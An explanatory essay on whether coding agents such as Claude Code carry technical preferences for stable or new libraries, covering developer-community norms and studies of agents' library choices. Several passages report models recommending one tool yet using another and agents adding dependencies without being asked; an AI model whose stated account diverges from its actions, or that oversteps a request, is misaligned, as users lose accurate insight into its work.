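# Developer culture in training data and the technical preferences of coding agents

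## What does it mean for a coding agent to have technical values?

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop to finish a software task. Developers tell the agent what result they want and usually leave the method open, so the agent makes many engineering decisions itself, such as which library to add, whether to patch old code or rewrite it, and whether a project with little recent activity is still safe to use. Different communities of developers have settled on different answers to these questions. Language models learned to program from those communities' code and discussions, and may have picked up some of their habits too.

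### A request for background jobs

Suppose a web shop emails order confirmations while the customer waits for the page to load. The owner asks an agent to move the emails into background jobs, which are tasks that wait in a queue until a separate process picks them up. The shop's dependencies (the outside packages it needs to run) already include a job library, which an older feature uses. The owner's request does not mention this library, and its last release is two years old.

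The agent could build on the existing library, replace it with a more actively maintained one, or write a small queue itself. Any of these can send the emails, but the choice reflects how much the agent values stability, meaning code that has run for years and needs no changes, relative to novelty.

A real package that comes close to this case is Bull, a job library for Node.js, the software that runs JavaScript on servers. The *bull* page on DepScope, a service that rates packages for AI agents, dates the last update to 18 December 2024. Socket's *Comparing version 4.16.4 to 4.16.5* shows that this release moved one dependency to a newer version to close a security hole. On the *bull* page of npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, the maintainers write that Bull is in maintenance mode, that they fix only bugs, and that anyone who wants new features should look at BullMQ, a rewrite.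 They also call Bull "a safe, battle tested library", and npm counts about 980,000 downloads a week. By contrast, the changelog of BullMQ (2026) lists nine releases between 14 and 26 October 2026.

A cautious engineer and an impatient one can both find support in these facts. Staying with Bull, first released in 2013, requires the smallest change, but fixes will be slow if something breaks. BullMQ has active maintainers, but somebody has to port the older feature, and the shop then depends on code that changes several times a week. A home-made queue avoids both packages, but its owner has to solve problems that Bull's developers have already worked through. For example, a process that runs a Bull job holds a lock on it. If a busy process fails to renew the lock in time, Bull treats the job as stalled and starts it again, so a customer may get two emails. Bull's developers document this and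 cap the restarts at one by default, whereas someone writing a forty-line queue has to anticipate the problem themselves.

*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) points out that a new library can duplicate something the project already has, or make later repairs harder, while every test still passes. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026), a plan for an experiment on when agents write code themselves and when they adopt a library, describes software dependencies as "commitments" and says that agents add them without explicit instruction.

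### Where a model's habits could come from

Training comes in stages, and each could affect the choice between Bull and BullMQ. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns from an enormous amount of text and code to predict each token (a word or part of one) from the tokens before it. Training reduces the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token that actually came next. The more often developers in the training text use a package in a given kind of project, the more probable that package's name becomes in a similar project. The objective rewards accurate prediction of what people wrote, regardless of whether they chose well.

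*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) lists whole repositories, commit histories (the record of every change), pull requests (proposed changes that other developers review) and build logs as the natural data of software development. These records often run to tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, too long for ordinary pretraining. The developers of coding models such as Qwen3-Coder-Next and GLM-5 now add a stage called midtraining, which uses hundreds of billions of tokens of long documents and agent sessions. Maintainers accept some pull requests and reject others, so a model trained on pull requests is exposed to developers' judgments about code as well as the code itself.

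Post-training then turns a predictor of text into something that carries out requests. In supervised training, the model imitates worked examples written by people or other models. In preference training, raters compare two answers to the same request, and the model shifts towards the kind they favour. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts tasks, each attempt receives a score, and the training program makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that this score, or reward, may come from tests that pass or fail or from a learned judge. A preference for new packages could come from whoever wrote the examples or rated the answers, or from the practice tasks. If the reward is for passing a test suite, Bull and BullMQ score the same, but an agent that practises on machines without internet access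 can install neither and would learn to write its own queue.

The finished model runs inside a harness, the program that supplies its instructions, tools and checks. The model receives the harness's standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's request. Course slides from UT Austin show one model scoring 52.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, with a stock harness and 66.5 with a better-engineered one. Those scores measure success, not technical preferences, but they are a reason to be wary of attributing whatever the agent does to the model alone.

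### Defaults and stances

A default is what a model does when neither the user nor the project has specified the choice. *Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured defaults by removing every relevant example from a small Python web application and asking agents to add a feature that could take two equally correct forms. It counted a form as the default if it appeared in more than half of an agent's runs. Across six such choices, such as whether to return a record's ID as a number or as text, four agents built on models from two companies made the same pick in 359 of 360 runs. When all the existing code used the opposite form, the agents followed it, again in 359 of 360 runs. However, the task text had also told them to keep to existing conventions, which accounts for some of this second result.

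By this definition, the web shop is an imperfect example, because Bull is already in the project and an agent that keeps it may only be following what is there. An app with no job library is a clearer example. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* tested Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, on starter projects with prompts that named no tool. Of the model's 17 picks for background jobs, six were custom code and five were ARQ, a light Python library. The sample is tiny, and Amplifying sells benchmarks of this kind to the makers of the tools.

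A technical stance is a consistent lean in a model's defaults on an engineering tradeoff, here mainly the one between stability and novelty. A single default is not enough to show a stance, and some defaults, such as a preference for numeric IDs, favor neither side. Choosing BullMQ over the older Bull would begin to look like a stance if the same model also chose the newer database layer and test runner, and kept doing so after someone reworded the request or changed the harness. A model's technical values, in this sense, are dispositions. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), a study of 20 models, similarly treats a preference as a tendency to choose one thing over another, which leaves open whether the model feels anything.

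### Ignorance, inability and obedience

An agent that keeps Bull may seem to favour stability when its model's training text simply ends before BullMQ, the rewrite of Bull, came out. The choice shows a stance only if the model has learned about the alternative and still doesn't pick it. Fable 5 had clearly learned about Celery, the incumbent Python job library, but rarely picked it. Amplifying found that the model named Celery as an alternative or in passing in 59% of its background-jobs answers and picked it in 6%.

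An agent may start moving a project from Bull to BullMQ, break an older feature, and put Bull back. A more skilful model with the same leaning would have finished the move. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives different formulas for skill and leaning. For a skill of level θ and a task of difficulty b, the chance of success is σ(a(θ − b)), where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and a sets its steepness, so more skill always helps. For a leaning of level θ, the chance is the product of two such curves, σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)), rescaled to peak at 1. Success is then likely only when θ lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u.

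Their example is a system that likes red and has to pick the fuller of two pots. With $100 in the red pot and $101 in the blue one, even a slight liking for red makes it choose wrong. With $200 in the blue pot, it can like red much more and still choose correctly. The researchers tested the idea on traits such as risk aversion, not on software, but it carries over easily enough. A team whose library has an open security hole needs an agent much more willing to replace things than a team whose library merely looks old does.

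An agent may also keep Bull because somebody told it to. Many projects have an instruction file, such as AGENTS.md, that the harness loads automatically, and a line forbidding new packages could determine the agent's choice regardless of the model's own preference. Such lines can have a large effect. When Zhu and colleagues added a rule about response format in four open-source projects, the number of runs that both worked and used the format rose from 0 to 117 out of 120. A user who never opened the file might think the agent's choice reflected the model's own preference.

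### What models say and what they do

Asking a model what it would choose or recommend is the easiest way to learn its stance, and its answer is called a stated preference. A revealed preference is what the model chooses when it does the work. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) takes this distinction from economics and related fields, where researchers have long known that people often choose differently from how they say they would. Wang and colleagues object that the study's test of revealed preferences was also hypothetical, since it only gave the model a more detailed story about a runaway trolley. In their own experiments, a model had to carry out the task it picked.

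Models don't reliably report their own preferences about code. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on pairs of Python solutions to the same problem that differed in one respect, such as the amount of commenting. Each model chose once between short descriptions of the two solutions and once between the solutions themselves. Models often chose one option from the descriptions and the opposite from the code. Some that looked consistent were choosing by position. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, matched its stated choice 90% of the time, but when the researchers swapped the order of the snippets, it kept choosing the same position rather than the same code. The experiment isn't a full test of revealed preference, because choosing between two finished snippets differs from writing code. For the web shop, the relevant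 evidence is the list of dependencies after the agent has finished.

### Three stances and where they might come from

The preference for stability or novelty is too broad to observe all at once, so it helps to split it into three. An agent that likes new tools picks a recent library when the app has no library for the task. An agent that is quick to rewrite code restructures the older feature as well when the owner asks only for an email job. An agent that is quick to drop projects that look dead would remove Bull just because its last release was long ago.

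A model can have one of these leanings without the others. ARQ, a lighter and newer tool, replaced Celery as Fable 5's favourite among named job tools, but a notice on its page in PyPI, the main Python registry, lists it as in "maintenance only mode" (*arq*, 2026). An agent that adds ARQ either does not object to that status or does not know about the notice. ARQ also had a release in April 2026, so a recent release does not prove that a project is still growing, just as Bull's old one does not prove neglect.

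The hypothesis is that stances of this kind come from developer communities. *The Future of Generative AI in Software Engineering* (2025), a vision paper from the European GENIUS project, suggests more generally that training data may carry the software community's flawed practices and bias models towards certain libraries, vendors and architectural styles. The narrower claim here is that engineering subcultures, groups of developers with shared habits and judgments about good software work, weigh stability and change differently, and that a model learns this weighting along with the code. If that is right, the same model should favour stability more when it works in the language of a cautious community than in the language of one that readily embraces change. This difference should already be present after pretraining, and doubling one community's share of the training text should shift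 the model's defaults.

Agents' technical preferences may have causes other than developer culture. Agents may simply choose the most direct way to write the code, which describes all six shared defaults that Zhu and colleagues found. Practical obstacles can also shape their choices. In one of the runs by Amplifying, Fable 5 wrote its own login code because Supabase, a hosted service, needs an account and keys that only a person can create. Post-training may also explain some preferences. In Amplifying's *Background Jobs*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose Celery in all its Python picks, while Claude Opus 4.5, whose training text ends in the same month, mostly chose lighter tools or custom code. This contrast is at most suggestive, because the two models may have trained on different text despite the shared end date. Even ruling out post-training rewards would not show that culture is the cause, since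 Wang and colleagues found preferences that training objectives do not easily explain, including an aversion to tedious work that training often rewards.

No study has yet traced a habit from a developer community, through a training corpus, to an agent's default. Testing this directly would be expensive, because it would require training two models that differ only in how much text each gets from a given community. Both would then go through the same post-training and be asked to implement background jobs. If they made the same choices over many such requests, it would be hard to defend the hypothesis that community habits in training data shape agents' defaults.

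## How do developer communities differ over stability and change?

Developers' attitudes to stability show most clearly when somebody wants to change a package that other software relies on. Programs use a package through its API, the set of functions and names it makes available to them. If the maintainer renames a function, every program that calls the old name fails until somebody edits it. Developers call this a breaking change. Either the maintainer has to keep the old name working alongside the new one or the package's users have to rewrite their code, and communities have different rules about who should do this extra work.

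### Who pays for a breaking change

In *How to Break an API*, Bogart, Kästner and colleagues (2016) compared three ecosystems that they chose because they expected them to contrast. An ecosystem here is a collection of packages that build on one another, together with the people who maintain them. Eclipse is a programming environment that companies such as IBM and SAP help fund and build products on. CRAN is the largest archive of packages for R, a language for statistics. The third, npm, hosts Bull and BullMQ. The researchers interviewed 28 developers by phone (nine from Eclipse, eleven from CRAN and eight from npm) and read each community's policies and public discussions.

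The rule in Eclipse is not to break other people's code. Developers who want a better interface add a new one beside the old one, so Eclipse contains names like IDetailPane2 and IDetailPane3. They mark old functions as deprecated, a warning not to use them in new code, but rarely delete them. One function was still in Eclipse more than eleven years after it was deprecated. As a result, a commercial plugin written ten years earlier would often run unmodified. Maintainers end up with cluttered code, and one recalled a time when almost half of a project's methods were deprecated. Several interviewees also thought that the old interfaces discouraged new developers, who wanted to work on something more modern.

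CRAN aims to keep the newest versions of all its packages compatible with each other. When a maintainer submits an update, CRAN also runs the tests of the packages that depend on it. The maintainer may still break those packages, but has to warn their authors first. If the authors don't adapt within a few weeks, CRAN may move their packages to an archive, which makes them harder to install. This creates work for maintainers on both sides, and one interviewee found it difficult to fit the deadlines of two weeks or a month around other projects. End users, many of them academics, benefit because they get packages that work together.

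On npm, maintainers may make breaking changes as long as they signal them in the version number. Under a convention called semantic versioning, a version has three parts, as in 4.16.5, and raising the first part signals a breaking change. Nobody reviews a package before it is published. npm can install two versions of the same package in one project, so users can stay on the old version and upgrade when it suits them. Some maintainers also support users who stay behind. Of the 100 most popular packages, 24 had at some point released an update to an older version.

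Bogart and colleagues attribute most of these differences to values. Eclipse developers put backward compatibility first, CRAN's put easy installation for end users first, and npm's want publishing and using packages to be quick and easy for developers. The communities differ mainly in whose time they are willing to take up, rather than in how much they like novelty. In all three, most interviewees said they avoided breaking changes when they could, and when they did make them, it was often to clean up old code.

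It is harder to say whether a community's values shaped its tools or the other way round. Because npm lets old and new versions coexist, a breaking change does less damage there, and a cautious Eclipse developer who moved to npm might soon behave like other npm developers. But Bogart and colleagues point out that npm's designer built it to be easy for developers, so values shaped the tool from the start. Interviews can't separate the two influences, and the researchers warn against generalising beyond their three cases. Either way, a coding agent that learned npm's habits and applied them to an Eclipse plugin would break code for users who expect never to have to repair it.

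The interviews are also relevant to the web shop's choice between a library and a home-made queue. Most of the CRAN and Eclipse developers who discussed dependencies wanted as few as possible, and some developers copied or rewrote another package's functions to avoid depending on it. Some npm and Eclipse developers didn't see dependencies as a burden, because they could keep an old version or trust the package not to change.

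The interviewees also disagreed about what low activity in a project means. Some used activity to distinguish maintained projects from abandoned research prototypes. One npm developer was happy with very active packages because many people watched over them, and with very quiet ones because they tended to be small and rarely changed, so they rarely broke anything.

### Eighteen ecosystems

The same team later surveyed developers in 18 ecosystems and posted some of the results to golang-nuts, a mailing list for Go programmers. Perl and Eclipse developers valued stability most, and users of Hackage, Haskell's package archive, valued it least. Node.js and Ruby developers cared a lot about getting updates to end users quickly, while Eclipse developers cared less about this. Rust developers were relatively willing to help maintain the packages they depended on.

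Haskell is only a few years younger than Perl, so a language's age does not explain how its users feel about stability. The results also make Perl and Haskell a natural pair for testing whether models pick up community values. However, the survey recorded how developers perceive their own communities, and people can describe their community's ideals more easily than its habits. The message to the Go list also gives only the order of the communities, and the size of the differences is on a separate website.

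### Promises not to break things

Go's developers have made compatibility an explicit promise. In the language's early days, they released weekly snapshots that could break users' programs. That ended in 2012 with Go 1 and *Go 1 and the Future of Go Programs*, which states the intention that programs written for Go 1 will keep compiling and running unchanged. The Go Blog's *Backward Compatibility, Go 1.21, and Go 2* describes how the developers try to keep this promise. An automatic test fails if anyone removes a function from the standard library. The team also tests each version in development on Google's own Go code, and usually withdraws or reworks a change that breaks something.

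Go updates still break some programs. Go 1.6 introduced a sorting method that was about 10% faster but put equal items in a different order. The documentation had never guaranteed an order, but some programs relied on the old one. Since Go 1.21, developers who update their Go tools can keep many old behaviours until they change the version number in their project's settings. The post sums up the attitude as "Boring is good" and rules out a Go 2 that would break Go 1 programs.

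Go's designers are very cautious about change, but not all of its package authors are. The survey found that Go package authors commonly make small updates without changing the version number, which makes it harder for users to tell what they are running. A model learns from the code of both groups.

Linux has an older and stricter rule that an update to the kernel, the core of the operating system, must not break anything that used to work for a user. The kernel documentation's *Handling regressions* calls this the "first rule of Linux kernel development" and collects remarks by Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, from 2011 to 2026. He considers it irrelevant whether the old behaviour was documented or even correct, so if people's programs depend on a bug, the bug has to stay. In 2019, just before a release, he removed a change that worked as its author intended, because it had exposed an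 unrelated bug that made one user's upgrade fail.

Torvalds introduced the rule because fixes kept causing new faults. Fixing sleep and wake on one computer would break them on another, and developers could not tell whether the kernel was improving overall. He allows a few exceptions, such as when there is no other way to close a serious security hole, or when someone reports a fault years later and most people already rely on the new behaviour.

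The rule protects people who use the kernel, but it doesn't cover the kernel's internal interfaces. Kernel developers change those "all the time", provided that whoever makes the change also repairs all the kernel code that used the old version. The kernel's history therefore combines large internal rewrites with great caution about breaking outside programs. A model could learn from it that large rewrites are normal without learning that this applies only to internal code.

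### The attraction of the new

The Go and Linux projects have written down their commitment to stability. But the best-known descriptions of communities that chase novelty come from those communities' critics, who had reasons to exaggerate.

In the early 2000s Jamie Zawinski, a programmer who had worked on the Netscape browser, accused the developers of GNOME, a desktop for Linux, of following the "cascade of attention-deficit teenagers" model. He complained that they let bug reports sit unread, rewrote the program because that was more fun than repairing it, and then closed the old reports without checking whether the bugs had gone. Luis Villa, who had decided to close the reports, replied in *I am the CADT; and advice on NEEDINFOing old bugs en masse* (2014). He agreed that projects can fall into this cycle, especially when the developers are young and write code for fun, but denied that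 GNOME had done so. He said GNOME 2 replaced an interface that small repairs could not have fixed, which left about half a dozen volunteers with several thousand reports about the old version, so they asked people to check whether their bugs still occurred.

Villa was defending his own decision, but he points out that GNOME then kept to a regular release schedule for most of a decade, which one wouldn't expect of people who get bored and start again. An outsider who sees a rewrite and many closed bug reports can't easily tell whether the developers were careless or had good reasons.

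Zawinski's criticism changed how at least one person behaved. *Cascade of attention-deficit teenagers* describes the only active maintainer of Metacity, a GNOME component with more than 500 open bugs. The maintainer expected a successor to replace Metacity soon, but felt unable to close the bugs for that reason because doing so would repeat the mistake Zawinski had described. A model trained on programmers' public writing is therefore exposed to both arguments against restarting projects and examples of people doing so.

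In *The Magpie Developer*, a post that had appeared by January 2008, Jeff Atwood, who later co-founded Stack Overflow, compares programmers to birds that collect shiny objects. He reproduces a cycle described by another blogger, David Megginson. Elite developers notice that too many ordinary programmers are using their language, so they move to a little-known one, write libraries for it and promote it. Senior developers follow and push for the language at work. Once everyone else has to learn it, the elite move on. Atwood observed that fashionable programmers were already leaving Ruby on Rails, a web framework, when most programmers had never used a language like Ruby. In a 2008 reply on the blog marco.org, another developer agreed and added that Rails had not lived up to its hype for anyone who tried to run a real product on it in 2006.

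Neither post offers any data. If Megginson is right about the cycle, the people who write a new tool's first libraries and tutorials are those who care most about its novelty, and much of this text appears before most programmers have used the tool.

### Choosing tools for a CV

Developers may also have a financial reason to prefer new tools. Résumé-driven development means choosing a technology because it will look good on a CV. Fritzsch, Wyrich and colleagues surveyed 591 people about it in 2020 (*Résumé-Driven Development*, 2021). Of these, 558 answered as developers or students and 130 as people who hire developers, with some answering as both. Among the developers and students, 82% believed that working with trending technologies made them more attractive to employers, but only 42% thought it made them better developers.

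Employers, however, seem to prefer experience in established technologies. Of those who hire, 39% said an applicant with such experience suited them better, 20% preferred one who knew the latest technologies, and the rest took no side. Yet 59% said that trends influence which technologies their job adverts mention, and 71% thought that applicants prefer to work with the latest tools. Employers may therefore advertise fashionable tools to attract developers, who conclude from the adverts that they need to learn them. *Resist the Hype!* (2023), a follow-up based on the same survey, warns that this cycle could become self-sustaining. It gives the example of a developer with too little fashionable experience who builds a simple web app and spreads it over 15 containers, which are separately packaged programs that somebody then has to maintain.

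The survey is weaker evidence of what developers build. Only about 20% said they had ever knowingly chosen a trending technology that was not ideal for the job. Fritzsch and colleagues also asked people to rank four influences on the choice of technology for a new project, where 4 was the most important. The project's requirements averaged 3.54, the skills of current employees 3.06, and trends 1.72. Some respondents may not have wanted to admit that they chose tools for their CVs, so trends may have more influence than they reported. About 90% of respondents lived in Germany, and the researchers recruited them through whatever channels they had, including a German developer magazine. The results could differ in the United States, where changing jobs is more common.

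### Who writes the public record

A model can learn only from developers who publish something it can be trained on. Scott Hanselman, a programmer at Microsoft, argued in *Dark Matter Developers* (2012) that most developers don't. He imagined a silent 99% who never blog, tweet or speak at conferences, and who work with mature tools, such as a ten-year-old Microsoft framework in a town council's office. He counted himself among the loud 1% who push for the next big thing. He presented this as a hypothesis, and his only evidence was that he had met such people. *Exoplanets* (2019), a short post on another programming blog, puts the visible share at 1% or 5% and suggests that these developers may be no more representative of the rest than stars are of the universe.

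*Real Dark Web*, a web developer's blog post, discusses an informal poll that fits the idea. In 2019 the designer Andy Bell asked his Twitter followers how they write CSS, the code that controls how web pages look. Of the 1,933 people who answered, 78% used plain CSS or Sass, a long-established extension of it, and only 16% used CSS-in-JS, a newer approach with very vocal supporters. But everyone who answered was on Twitter, so the poll did not reach Hanselman's silent developers. At most it suggests that even among people who are active online, the most widely used tools are not the ones discussed most.

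It seems plausible that people who launch, migrate or rewrite software post more than people who maintain it, since moving a company to a new database usually gives someone more to write about than keeping the old one running for another year. If so, public writing would make change look more common and more successful than it is.

The best available data only partly support this idea. Pagano and Maalej (2012), in *How do open source communities blog?*, studied about 50,000 posts by some 1,100 bloggers in the Eclipse, GNOME, PostgreSQL and Python communities. By matching bloggers' names with those of people who had committed code to these projects, they found that people who had committed no code wrote 59% of the posts. In Eclipse, some of the frequent bloggers were "evangelists", who promoted the software without helping to develop it. Blogging also peaked after new releases, and the developers'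 favourite topics included features. These findings suggest that bloggers write more about what is new than about upkeep.

Contrary to the conjecture, developers were more likely to blog after fixing faults than after building something new or restructuring old code. The communities also varied widely, with developers writing 81% of GNOME's posts but only 13% of PostgreSQL's. The blogs came from official community pages, where a board usually chooses the contributors, so they may not resemble the personal blogs and company announcements in which people describe their migrations.

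Blogs are also only part of what developers write. Pagano and Maalej found that a post had about 14 times as many words as a commit message, the note attached to a code change. But the four communities had about eleven commits for every post, so the two add up to roughly the same number of words. Maintainers may barely appear on blogs and still leave a long record in commit messages and code. Nobody appears to have measured how much public text comes from people who replace software and how much from people who maintain it, so the idea that the first group writes more is a conjecture.

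## Do models choose new tools or established ones?

Language models from 2023 and 2024 strongly favoured old, widely used libraries. Coding agents from 2026 choose several newer tools over established rivals when they start a web app, but they stick to old tools for other jobs and write more of the code themselves. Researchers gave the two groups quite different tasks, so the change may be smaller than it looks.

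### Familiar libraries and Python everywhere

*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models released by late 2024, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral-7B. The models answered single prompts rather than working as agents, with no system prompt and no existing project to look at.

To study libraries, the researchers took 525 Python tasks from BigCodeBench, a collection of programming problems with reference solutions. None of the task descriptions named a library that the reference solution used. The researchers asked each model to answer every task three times, using an external library of its choice.

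All eight models relied most on the same three libraries: NumPy for arrays of numbers, pandas for tables and Matplotlib for charts. They used NumPy in 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution doesn't use it. NumPy may have been a reasonable choice in some of these, because a task can have several good solutions and the prompt required an external library. But the models' preferences stayed similar when the researchers varied how strict this requirement was.

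Each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries, close to the total of 34 in the reference solutions. Twist and colleagues also found the models' counts surprising because Python has thousands of popular libraries, but the similar count in the reference solutions makes them less so.

The researchers then asked each model to write the initial code for five kinds of project, 100 times each. For a web server, 88% of answers used Flask, a framework released in 2010, and 9% used FastAPI, released in 2018. The models differed widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used FastAPI more often than Flask (48% to 39%), while five of the eight models never used FastAPI.

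Twist and colleagues conclude that models overlook newer libraries with more momentum. They measured momentum by the growth in GitHub stars, which are bookmarks developers give to projects they like. Some of their cases fit this conclusion. For example, no model used Polars, a library for working with tables, released in 2020, although it was gaining stars twice as fast as pandas. But for distributed computing, which spreads work over several machines, the models preferred Dask (2015) to Ray (2016) and Celery (2009). Celery is older than Dask and has more stars, so a preference for older or more popular libraries can't explain why the models chose Dask over it. Dask works closely with NumPy and pandas, so the models may prefer it because of the same tendency to treat every problem as data science.

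The models favoured Python even more strongly, using it for at least 90% of ordinary benchmark tasks when prompts named no programming language. The researchers then chose five projects, such as a low-latency trading platform, for which developers would usually prefer another language. They tested eight models on each project, and Python was the most common choice in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project (58%). No model used Rust, which developers often choose for fast and memory-safe programs. For the trading platform, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly used languages other than Python, namely Java and C++.

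Python is a reasonable language for a quick prototype, and a request for "initial code" can sound like a request for one. But the models often recommended other languages for the same projects, which weakens this defence of their use of Python.

### Recommending one thing and using another

Twist and colleagues asked the models to list the best libraries or languages for each project in order. They compared this ranking with how often the models had used each option, using a measure called Kendall's tau. It looks at every pair of options and checks whether both rankings put them in the same order. If C pairs agree and D pairs disagree, then

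τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

A τ of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Suppose a model recommends FastAPI, then Flask, then Django, but uses Flask most, then FastAPI, then Django. Two of the three pairs agree and one disagrees, so τ is 1/3. The researchers used τ_b, which corrects for ties.

For libraries, only nine of the 40 comparisons showed a statistically significant match between what a model recommended and what it used, with values from 0.41 to 0.73. For languages, none did. This doesn't prove that the models' advice and behaviour were unrelated, because rankings of a few items can be similar and still fail a significance test. A simpler count gives stronger evidence of a mismatch, as the language that a model recommended first was the one it used most in just seven of 40 cases.

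These models are now out of date, so their preferences are weak evidence of what agents choose today. But because the tools they recommended differed from the ones they used, it is still worth checking whether newer studies record what an agent installed or only what it recommended.

### What Claude Code picks

The largest published set of choices by a single agent comes from Amplifying, which sells such measurements to toolmakers. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave Claude Code 2,430 prompts on four small starter projects: a web app in Next.js (a JavaScript framework), a Python service in FastAPI, a browser app in React, and a command-line tool in Node.js.

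The prompts covered 20 kinds of tool, with five wordings for each, and never named a product. Ong and Vikati gave every prompt to three models three times each and reset the project after each answer. They then used a separate Claude Code session to identify the main choice in each answer, and it found one in 2,073 of them. They checked 50 of these results by hand, and about 85% were right.

In some categories, Claude almost always picked the same tool. GitHub Actions made up 94% of its picks for automatic testing and release, Stripe 91% for payments, and shadcn/ui 90% for buttons, menus and other interface parts. Claude also picked some newer tools more often than well-known older ones. For testing, it picked Vitest 101 times and Jest seven times. For managing the data that a web page displays, it picked Zustand 57 times and never picked Redux, although it mentioned Redux in 23 answers.

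Claude also often chose older tools. In the Python project, it always chose pytest for testing, and its usual database was PostgreSQL, which dates from the 1990s. In 252 answers, or 12% of all picks, it chose no product and wrote the feature itself.

Ong and Vikati call this a study of revealed preferences, but that is only partly true, because it counts Claude's answers as picks whether the prompt was a task ("Add user authentication") or a request for advice ("i need a database, what should i use"). The older models often ignored their own recommendations, so the totals may be a poor guide to what Claude would install without being asked for an opinion.

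The choices were fairly stable. When a model got the same prompt three times in the same project, it gave the same answer every time in 73% of cases. Rewording the question changed the top tool about a quarter of the time, mostly for tasks with no dominant product, such as caching and background jobs.

### Do newer models prefer newer tools?

Ong and Vikati report a "recency gradient", in which newer Claude models pick newer tools. Their best example is the choice of library for connecting a Next.js app to its database. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose Prisma, from 2019, in 79% of its picks, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose it in 40%. Claude Opus 4.6 chose Drizzle, from 2022, every time.

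The percentages and totals in the study imply that Prisma fell from 11 of 14 picks to six of 15 and then to none of 15. Chance is unlikely to explain such a large drop. However, each model's 14 or 15 picks come from only five questions, so they are weaker evidence than picks from 14 or 15 separate tasks would be.

The other examples are much weaker:

- In the Next.js project, BullMQ fell from 50% to 40% of the picks for background jobs, while Inngest, a newer service, rose from 40% to 50%. With ten picks per model, each tool moved by a single pick.
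- In the Python project, Celery fell from 100% to 0%. It lost mainly to a simple job feature that comes with FastAPI, which the project already used, and to custom code.
- For caching, which means keeping a copy of data that is slow to fetch, Redis lost ground to the cache in Next.js and to caches that Claude wrote itself.

In the Celery and Redis cases, the later models added fewer outside tools, which is different from preferring new ones. That leaves Prisma and Drizzle as the only good evidence for the gradient among the five examples Ong and Vikati highlight.

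Their suggested explanation, that newer models have seen more recent training data, is also doubtful, because Amplifying's July 2026 follow-up gives the same training data end date, August 2025, for all three models. Comparing Sonnet with Opus also mixes the effect of a model's age with that of its size, since Opus is Anthropic's larger and more expensive line. Opus 4.6 also chose Prisma less often than Opus 4.5 did, so model size can't fully explain the decline, but differences in post-training could.

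Later models did not consistently move toward newer tools. Claude Fable 5 chose Drizzle 13 times and Prisma once, but Claude Opus 4.8, whose training data ends in the same month, still chose Prisma for some requests. In the Python project, the February models mostly chose SQLModel, a fairly recent library built on the much older SQLAlchemy. Fable chose SQLAlchemy itself in 73% of its picks, a change that a general preference for new tools would not explain.

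Agents may also pick newer tools simply because they are better for these projects. Amplifying notes that several of Fable's favourites are lighter than the tools they displaced, including Drizzle, which displaced Prisma, and ARQ, which displaced Celery. An agent that picks Drizzle because it needs less setup is making an engineering judgment, and would presumably pick an older library with the same advantage. Counting picks can't distinguish a preference for lighter tools from a preference for newer ones, because in most of these comparisons the newer tool is also the lighter one.

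### Writing the code instead of adding a tool

In its follow-up, Amplifying gave Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 the same prompts it had used in February. The most noticeable change was that both wrote custom code for features far more often than the earlier models had. The table shows custom code as a share of picks.

| Kind of feature | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
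| All 20 kinds | 11% | 12% | 14% | 21% | 21% |
| Caching | 0% | 27% | 33% | 46% | 57% |
| Error tracking and monitoring | 12% | 24% | 32% | 35% | 42% |
| Forms | 18% | 15% | 27% | 59% | 48% |
| Login | 52% | 50% | 42% | 50% | 64% |
| Email | 32% | 15% | 17% | 32% | 34% |
| Feature flags | 66% | 64% | 78% | 75% | 71% |

Caching and monitoring show a steady rise. Email and feature flags (switches that turn a feature on for some users) show no clear trend.

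Fable's caches illustrate why a capable model might do this. In one answer, it reasoned that an in-memory cache was enough for an app that runs as a single process. It kept the code small so that somebody could replace it with Redis once the app ran on several machines. Fable noted Redis as the later replacement for all 16 of its custom caches. Across all kinds of features, it named a product to move to for 53 of its 163 custom solutions.

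Amplifying attributes the rise to the newer generation of models, because Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 were within a point of each other. But it tested the older models in February and the newer ones months later, and Claude Code's own instructions may have changed in between. The starter projects also make custom code more attractive than it would be elsewhere, because an app with no users and no database has little need for a separate caching server.

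Custom code is hard to place on a scale from old tools to new ones. The CRAN and Eclipse developers who copied functions to avoid depending on other packages did so partly because those packages might change. An agent that writes its own job queue also avoids that risk. But nobody has run that queue in production, whereas even a new library usually has some users who have found its worst faults. An agent that writes its own code out of caution about dependencies can therefore end up with the least tested option.

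Models also seem to agree more on whether to build or buy than on which product to buy. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 answered 248 of the same prompts. They agreed on whether to write the code themselves in 95% of cases, but on the exact choice in only 80%. When asked for a feature-flag service, for example, Fable chose PostHog all nine times, while Opus 4.8 chose it five times and otherwise picked LaunchDarkly or Statsig.

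### Other agents make other choices

All of these results come from Anthropic's models in Anthropic's harness. *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (Ong, 2026) compares Claude Code running Opus 4.6 with OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.3. Ong gave both agents the same prompts on five small projects and covered 12 kinds of tool, most of which were not in the February study.

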